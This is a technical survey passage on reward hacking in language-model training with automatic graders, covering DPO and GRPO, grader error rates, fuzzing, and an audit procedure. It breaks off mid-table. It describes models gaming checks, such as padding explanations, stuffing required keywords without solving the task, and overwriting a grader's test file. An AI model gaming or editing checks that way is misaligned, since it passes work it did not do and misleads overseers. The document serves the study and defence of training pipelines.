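# Reward hacking when automatic checks supply the preferences for training language models

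## Preference training, automatic graders and reward hacking

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. Someone collects two answers to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on these preference pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. Developers use preference training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, because a model that learns to predict what people write also learns their mistakes.

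In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, people judge the model's outputs. A program can do this instead, and any automatic procedure that scores or accepts a model's output is called a grader. For example, *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to choose between continuations of Icelandic text. In the paper's illustration, the parser finds no valid structure for a continuation with *Ég* ("I") where the grammar requires *Mig* ("me"), but it can parse the version with *Mig*. This gives a preference for the version with *Mig* without a human annotator.

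### From pairs to a training loss

Human preferences are noisy. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, asked several people to compare the same summaries, the raters agreed with each other 65 percent of the time in one comparison and 87 percent in another, where one side was usually much worse. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is a standard way to describe choices of this kind. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

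$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to the hidden scores and then trains the language model to earn a high score from it. The reward model is only accurate on text similar to the text it learned from, so the objective also charges the language model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model:

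$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to answer $y$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model.

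The best possible $\pi$ has a closed form, and the derivation is short. With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The score can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

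The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the whole expression becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not involve $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, the optimum is

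$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and which score 0 and 1. The ideal model writes the second answer with probability 0.45 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.9996 at $\beta = 0.1$, whether or not that answer deserved its score.

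Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads this result backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but such differences. What remains, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the implicit reward. A language model together with its reference model already defines a scoring function, and no separate reward model is necessary. For the model in training, write the implicit reward as $h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

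$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is its size, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\theta$ are the parameters of the model $\pi_\theta$. When $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

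The loss uses only the program's ranking of the two answers, so a narrow win counts the same as a large one unless someone selects or weights the pairs. A deterministic program always ranks a given pair the same way, whereas the Bradley-Terry model was built for judges who sometimes change their verdicts. With no disagreement in the labels, widening the margin between $y_w$ and $y_l$ always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimizes it.

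Rafailov and colleagues used automatic preference labels when they introduced DPO. In one experiment, they took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive text in each of the six possible pairs as preferred. DPO achieved higher reward for a given amount of drift from the original model than the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. However, they had defined the classifier's score as the goal, and the two differ outside such a controlled test.

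### Online training and verifiable rewards

The main alternative to DPO is to score fresh answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in that work) and scores them all. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass a check worth 1 point, the mean is 0.25, each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, again with a KL penalty. The group mean replaces the second large network that earlier methods needed to estimate how good an answer should be. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares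 with the others in its group, which is why GRPO usually runs with many samples per prompt. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes or every answer fails.

*Tulu 3* (2024) coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program's check replaces the learned reward model. An answer received a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise, minus the KL penalty, and training used roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 later popularized the combination of RLVR and GRPO, and according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, most open reasoning models now use it.

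Such a check can also produce preference pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same mathematics verifier to train models with both DPO and GRPO. For DPO, they drew the chosen answer at random from the correct ones and the rejected answer from the incorrect ones, and skipped any prompt whose answers were all correct or all incorrect.

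Their paper also distinguishes online from offline training using $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. At $s = 1$, every batch comes from the current model, and training is fully online. If the model is never refreshed, all the answers come from the starting model, and training is offline, on stored pairs. Any refresh schedule in between is semi-online. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the related term "on-policy" for pairs written by the model in training or by a recent checkpoint of it. Stored pairs can therefore start out on-policy and become outdated as the model changes.

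The distinction affects how a grader's mistakes get into the model. With stored pairs, grading is finished before training starts, so the model can learn only the grading mistakes already in the file. In online training, the grader keeps scoring new text as training pushes the model towards high scores. If the model produces a kind of bad answer that passes, the next updates make such answers more common, and the grader then rewards more of them.

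### What serves as a grader, and why

A parser is one kind of automatic check. *SAGA* uses Greynir, an Icelandic parser that analyses whole sentences with a hand-written grammar, as *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019-2023* (2020) describes. Greynir rejects sentences with errors of case or agreement. Another kind, the execution check, runs the model's output and tests the result. For example, a test suite can call a function the model has written and compare the results with the expected values.

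Answer matching is the usual grader for mathematics. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* extracted the last number from each solution and compared it with the answer key. The same answer can be written in different ways, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a dedicated matching library. They also removed multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning, and proofs, which have no final answer to match.

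Other graders assess qualities that no answer key covers. Some use a list of yes-or-no conditions. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) used one language model to extract rules from examples of human preference and a second to check each answer against each rule. The reward is the fraction of rules that the answer satisfies. A judging model instead scores the answer as a whole. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model that takes the request and the reply as input and returns a single number.

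Automatic graders are attractive partly because they save money. Once a grader is built, each further verdict takes only a little computing time. This matters most in online training, where, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* notes, frequent calls to a judge can raise costs considerably. Building the grader can still be expensive. Wang and Xiong automated rule writing because good handwritten rules take expertise and often need reworking for each new use.

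Without an automatic grader, some languages would have no preference data. Icelandic makes up only 2.7 percent of the Nordic Pile, the corpus used to train the main model in *SAGA*, and qualified annotators are scarce. But Icelandic does have parsers, which linguists built from decades of work on annotated text. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues see a similar opportunity for many small languages, because such tools already capture human judgement in a form that a program can apply to new sentences.

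Automatic checks are also repeatable. A parser gives the same verdict on the same sentence every time, and anyone can rerun it. Models used as judges are fairly consistent, but much less so than a parser. When Wang and Xiong asked their checking model the same rule questions 100 times with random sampling switched on, the more common of the two verdicts made up about 83 percent of the total on average, compared with about 54 percent for coin tosses. A repeatable grader can still be inaccurate. Any grader accepts some bad outputs (false positives) and rejects some good ones (false negatives). A deterministic grader makes the same mistake on the same text every time, so a model trained on its verdicts can learn the mistake.

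### Proxy reward and true reward

The score that a grader gives is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the designer wants, which the grader only approximates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how the two come apart. They consider policies, meaning ways of behaving (for a language model, its probabilities over answers), and write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

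$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

A change in behavior can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen does no harm, because the proxy never ranks a cleaning plan above one with a higher true reward.

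The same thing can happen with grammar. Suppose the proxy is the share of sentences that a parser accepts. One model writes varied paragraphs in which eight out of ten sentences parse, so it scores 0.8. Another repeats "The dog is old." and scores 1.0, though its text is worse. The problem is using grammaticality as a proxy for good writing. A more accurate parser would not fix this, because the repeated sentences are grammatical. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues note that a model in their setting can raise its parse score by writing text that is repetitive or too simple.

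Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, whereas reward hacking happens in a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues count a pair as hackable if the two functions rank any two policies in opposite orders, even policies that training would never reach. They prove that hardly any proxy is unhackable if every possible policy counts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome, which is that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes that definition as the less strict of the two. It is still too narrow in practice, because a run has also failed if the score climbs and the writing gets no better. A working definition of reward hacking is therefore a rise in the proxy reward during training while the true reward stalls or falls.

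Reward hacking often looks like success at first. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the true and proxy rewards rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses, sometimes abruptly, while the proxy keeps rising. The training methods themselves offer little protection. The optimum above multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of whatever score it received, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The KL penalty limits how far the model can move, but it applies equally to good and bad changes.

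Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues ask whether a parser's preferences stay reliable once a model is optimised against them, which is a harder question than whether a parser can score text. The same question applies to test suites, answer keys and rule lists. In each case, developers need to know when a fixed program can stand in for human preference and how to tell when it no longer does. The training score cannot reveal this failure, because it rises in both good runs and hacked ones. Detecting it requires an independent evaluator, a second measure of quality that is never used as a reward.

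## Testing the grader before training

A developer can find many of a grader's faults before training by running it on outputs of known quality. This takes much less compute than a training run and shows which kinds of bad output would earn a reward.

### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, identify four points where errors enter. One is the reference that the grader compares answers with, because a wrong reference leads to a wrong verdict even when the comparison is perfect. About 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, are wrong, and 62 percent of a sample of database-query problems had annotation errors.

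Errors also arise when the grader extracts the final answer from a longer response. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the extraction method alone can change a model's score by up to 10 points.

An automatic check can be too strict or too loose, or it can test the wrong property. For example, the proof-checking language Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

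A model that runs code may be able to overwrite the grader's test file and pass without solving the task. Running the grader on stored outputs will not reveal this vulnerability, so developers have to check file permissions separately.

### Error rates by type of grader

The false positive rate, FP, is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts. The false negative rate, FN, is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Studies of mathematics graders often report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the grader accepts (1 − FN).

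Rule-based mathematics graders rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular graders on responses from a strong reasoning model. Precision was above 99 percent for all three, but average recall was 86 percent and fell to 78 percent on the hardest data set. The graders' recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

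Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found graders' false negatives without human labelling. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection must be a false negative. Four widely used graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these rewrites. Two were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9 percent of cases. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection.

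Xin also made correct answers wrong, for example by adding one. Three graders rejected all of these off-by-one answers. The fourth accepted those where the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent. It also returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the correct rewrites. Xin recommends reporting coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, because a grader that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

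Test suites tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. They report that an attacker with repeated attempts found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, and a single attempt succeeded on 18.4 percent.

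Stricter tests can also be wrong. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on the original tests and examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests. Only about 48 percent were definitely wrong. Counting them all as false positives would have roughly doubled the original tests' apparent error rate.

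Language models used as graders tend to err towards accepting answers. On 500 MATH problems, one model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. Some models even accept responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On such responses, Llama-3-70B had an average false positive rate of 80.6 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1.

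These tendencies have exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. When language models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks and who built it, so a developer cannot assume that a parser or a new test suite will have the typical error rates.

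### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose that a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that its errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad. A good output then earns $1 - \mathrm{FN}$ on average, and a bad one earns $\mathrm{FP}$. The difference is

$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FN}) - \mathrm{FP} = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

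If $r^*$ is the true reward, 1 for good and 0 for bad, the average score is $\mathrm{FP} + J r^*$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant FP and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$. A perfect grader has $J = 1$, and one that guesses at random has $J = 0$. On the 500 MATH problems above, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based grader and 0.50 for the language model.

After GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is $J/\sigma$. If $a$ is the share of good answers, the pass rate is $q = \mathrm{FP} + Ja$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model how $a$ changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer,

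$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, a^2 (1-a)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, stays put if $J$ is zero and falls if $J$ is negative. A model that never produces a good answer ($a = 0$) learns nothing, even from a perfect grader.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the test suite's pass/fail results. The model solved about 12.8 percent of validation problems before training.

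| $J$ | FP | FN | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

In the two runs at $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula suggests that this is because a grader with false negatives alone rarely passes an answer when only 13 percent of answers are good, so $\sigma$ is small and each pass gets a large weight. The advantage $J/\sigma$ is about 1.5 with false negatives alone and 0.7 with false positives alone.

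In the theory, any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy, and noise only delays it. The experiment stopped after 1,410 updates with the noisy runs still behind, so it does not show whether they would have caught up. When training includes a KL penalty, the theory implies that random errors also lower the final accuracy, because the pull towards the reference model balances the reward at a point that depends on $J$. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

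### Random and systematic errors

The calculation above does not hold for systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or the output. The grader that accepted off-by-one answers had a false positive rate of 16 percent on them overall, but it accepted none below 10,000 and all of them above. Random errors partly cancel out over many samples, but a systematic error rewards the same wrong answer every time.

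The most dangerous grader errors are exploitable ones, false positives tied to a feature that the model can learn to produce. Suppose a grader accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and the untrained model uses the phrase in one of every thousand wrong answers. If the grader makes no other mistakes, FP is 0.1 percent and $J$ is 0.999. Once training makes the phrase common, most wrong answers pass. The measured $J$ applies only to the outputs used to measure it, and controlled experiments confirm that the pattern of errors can matter more than their initial rate.

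Not every systematic false positive is exploitable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original MBPP tests but failed additional tests. These counts predicted which tasks would later have such programs earning rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the share of rewards going to these programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and a model trained on the additional tests instead did only 0.2 points better on unseen tasks. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training might give a different result.

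A grader can be highly accurate on a fixed test set and still make errors that can be exploited. Huang and colleagues found that some judging models became more accurate after training on labelled verdicts, but were easier to exploit when they supplied the reward.

### Selection error and an exact true reward

Pass and fail rates do not fully describe a grader that returns scores on a scale or ranks outputs for preference pairs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures selection error, the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs of different true quality. A tie counts as half an error, so a grader that cannot tell better outputs from worse ones has a selection error of 0.5.

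Measuring this precisely requires knowing the true reward, which is rarely possible. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore built a task in which a program can calculate it. A set of rules allows or blocks each request from a software agent, based on ten features such as the user's role, the tool and the destination. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A good explanation cites the features that caused the decision and leaves out the rest.

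The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation covers. The true reward is

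$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It covered a complete minimal set, so $P = 0.375$, $R = 1$ and the true reward was 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven types of degraded grader, each with one fault that developers might introduce. They measured selection error on explanations with known citations, including some that cited every feature and some that gave no reasons. Next they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each grader, while the exact program also scored every output. The true reward on unseen rule sets was 0.731 before training.

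| Grader | What it rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the right features and no others | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Covering a minimal set, with no cost for extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
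| Extraction noise, 5% | Exact score after random changes to the cited features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | Same, with more changes | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | Same, with more changes | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Exact score with similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Exact score for rules with one missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
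| Judging model | Exact score, with a language model identifying the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Where the last column has two values, they come from two random seeds. The judging model's selection error comes from a second audit, on the rule sets used in training.

In one of the four kinds of training outcome, the model learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. This happened with both the sufficiency grader and the recall-only grader. In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score reached 0.940 on unseen rule sets while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from about 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

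With the outcome-only grader, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, because almost every explanation stated the right decision and all the answers in a group received the same score. Random changes to the citations weakened the training signal. At 5 percent the model still improved, but at 15 and 30 percent it ended below its starting point. The remaining graders did little or no harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly even when their scores were wrong. The outdated rules scored explanations far too low, yet both models trained on them improved about as much as those trained on the exact reward.

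Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded whether each grader was optimistic, scoring explanations above their true reward on average, or pessimistic. They define damage as the final true reward with the exact grader minus that with the degraded one. Across 13 runs, it roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produced an update. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ on the training rule sets and $u = 0.547$, which gives 0.207, close to the observed 0.204. However, the authors measured these values of $s$ after the runs had finished, so the formula describes the results and did not predict them.

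The authors then repeated the work with different software and eight further configurations, including a second model family. The four outcomes recurred, and the sufficiency grader did some damage in all 10 runs, clearly in 7. But the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in the number of trained parameters and in numerical precision did not explain this. Optimistic graders still did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio was too uncertain to compare with the original.

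That asymmetry may not hold everywhere. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. The GRPO formula can also produce this pattern. If 90 percent of answers are already good and $J = 0.3$, the advantage $J/\sigma$ is about 0.7 with false negatives alone and 1.8 with false positives alone. For hard problems, the order is reversed.

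The padding also carried over to rules adapted from real software policies. The padded explanations had a higher average $F_1$ than any other model's explanations on these rules, because citing nearly everything gave very high recall. Seeing the fault required looking at precision and recall separately. No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, and all the tasks involved explaining allow-or-block decisions.

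### Searching for outputs that fool the grader

A set of ordinary outputs may not include the ones that exploit a grader. Testers can search for these with fuzzing, a software testing technique that gives a program many unusual inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed graders for mathematics, code and JSON tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as send an email.

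Ray wrote a flawed grader and a stricter one for each task, then generated answers, most of them wrong, by changing templates. Answers that only the flawed grader accepts are candidate exploits. The flawed mathematics grader took the first number it found anywhere in the response, and it accepted 83.2 percent of the wrong outputs. The tool-call grader checked that the required fields existed but not what they contained, and it accepted 86.9 percent. The code grader ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted 55.7 percent. Because Ray planted the flaws and designed answers to trigger them, these figures are weak evidence of the error rates of real graders.

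The repairs are more informative. Ray added checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted after each step |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after a check for contradictory answers; 0 after tightening the numerical tolerance |
| JSON tool calls | 437 of 500 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicate fields; 0 after requiring nothing but a JSON object |
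| Code | 55 of 100 at first; 26 after ignoring printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests |

A search that uses only the grader's score can find such flaws quickly. When choosing from a fixed pool of answer templates, it found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. Ray also ran a simple optimiser that kept and altered high-scoring templates. With the flawed mathematics grader, the average reward reached 0.967, but the stricter grader accepted only 15.4 percent of the answers. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiment does not show how often one would exploit these flaws.

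Ray's tests of existing software show that a grader can have a low false positive rate because it cannot read the responses. A JSON validator accepted no wrong cases because it could not read any of them. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases, all of them responses that mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. An alternative grader accepted none, but it could read only 76 percent of the responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify.

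### An audit procedure

These results suggest the following order of work, with the cheapest checks first.

1. **Fix the grader's settings and inspect its references.** Record the software version and the extraction rules, since two configurations of one library can disagree on half of all cases. Check a sample of the reference answers by hand, and make sure the model cannot edit the tests.

2. **Test answers with known verdicts.** Run each reference answer through the grader, then harmless rewrites of it, then versions with a deliberate error. Count crashes separately from rejections.

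3. **Grade real outputs by hand.** Sample from the model that will be trained, and include both accepted and rejected outputs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of 177 outputs, 101 accepted and 76 rejected. The researchers had given up on judging the grader's source code, because this was slow and subjective. To turn such samples into error rates, use the overall acceptance rate. Suppose a grader accepts 40 percent of outputs, 5 percent of the accepted ones are bad and 10 percent of the rejected ones are good. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 20 of the 560 bad ones and rejects 60 of the 440 good ones. FP is then 3.6 percent, FN is 13.6 percent and $J$ is about 0.83. Small samples can miss rare faults. Even if 100 accepted outputs are all good, the true share of bad ones could be as high as 3 percent.

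4. **Measure selection error.** Build pairs in which one output is clearly better, and include degenerate outputs such as padded, empty and repetitive text. Note which features the grader wrongly prefers, and whether it scores outputs too high or too low on average.

5. **Attack the grader, repair it and test it again.** *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this with three language-model agents. One looks for a way to pass without doing the task, another patches the grader, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The last check matters because a patch can easily replace false positives with false negatives.

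6. **Run a short pilot.** Count the groups of answers with identical scores, which produce no update. Then repeat the hand grading on outputs from the partly trained model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judging model without reference answers correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

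## Combining several checks into one reward

A single check measures one property of an answer, and a model can often satisfy it while failing at everything else. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models using programs that check explicit constraints, such as a minimum word count. One prompt asked for the most profitable discount at a flower shop and required certain keywords. An over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold without working out the discount.

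Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this effect in five model configurations. On average, training on constraint checks alone raised the share of test prompts whose constraints the models met from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, but lowered a judging model's rating of the answers from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

When a check misses something, the obvious remedy is to add another check for it. *SAGA*, for example, combines parse quality with diversity. A composite reward turns the scores into one number, and its formula determines how much a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another.

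### Sum, product and gate

For two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ between 0 and 1, three common formulas are

$$\text{sum: } w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 \qquad \text{product: } s_1 s_2 \qquad \text{gate: } s_1 \text{ if } s_2 \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights and $\tau$ is a minimum that an answer must reach before anything else counts. Suppose answer A follows the rules perfectly but is nearly worthless, and answer B breaks a few rules but is good:

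| Answer | Rule check | Quality | Sum (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Product | Quality gate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.7 |

A has the higher total. Its lead of 0.3 on the rule check adds 0.24 points, while B's lead of 0.8 on quality adds only 0.16, so A's rule score outweighs its poor quality. In a preference pair, A would be the chosen answer.

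The sum ranks B first if the weight on the rule check is below about 0.73, but a high score on one check can still make up for a zero on the other. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1.0 on rules and 0 on quality beats one that scores 0.3 on rules and 0.6 on quality, by 0.50 to 0.45.

A product also allows some compensation, since scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same result as 0.6 and 0.6. But no other score can make up for a zero, so the result depends on where each scale starts. If quality ran from 3 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the product would rank A first, by 3.1 to 2.73. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, and their output needs rescaling before it goes into a product.

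The gate removes A regardless of its rule score. However, it gives no extra reward for quality above the threshold, and it gives full credit to an answer that scores 0.31 but none to one that scores 0.29.

### When one term is easier to earn

Adding rewards together is especially risky when one is much easier to earn than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two models on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (word fragments). Some short solutions are correct, so the two goals are compatible. The table shows the share of unseen problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts, and the average length of its answers.

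| Reward | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
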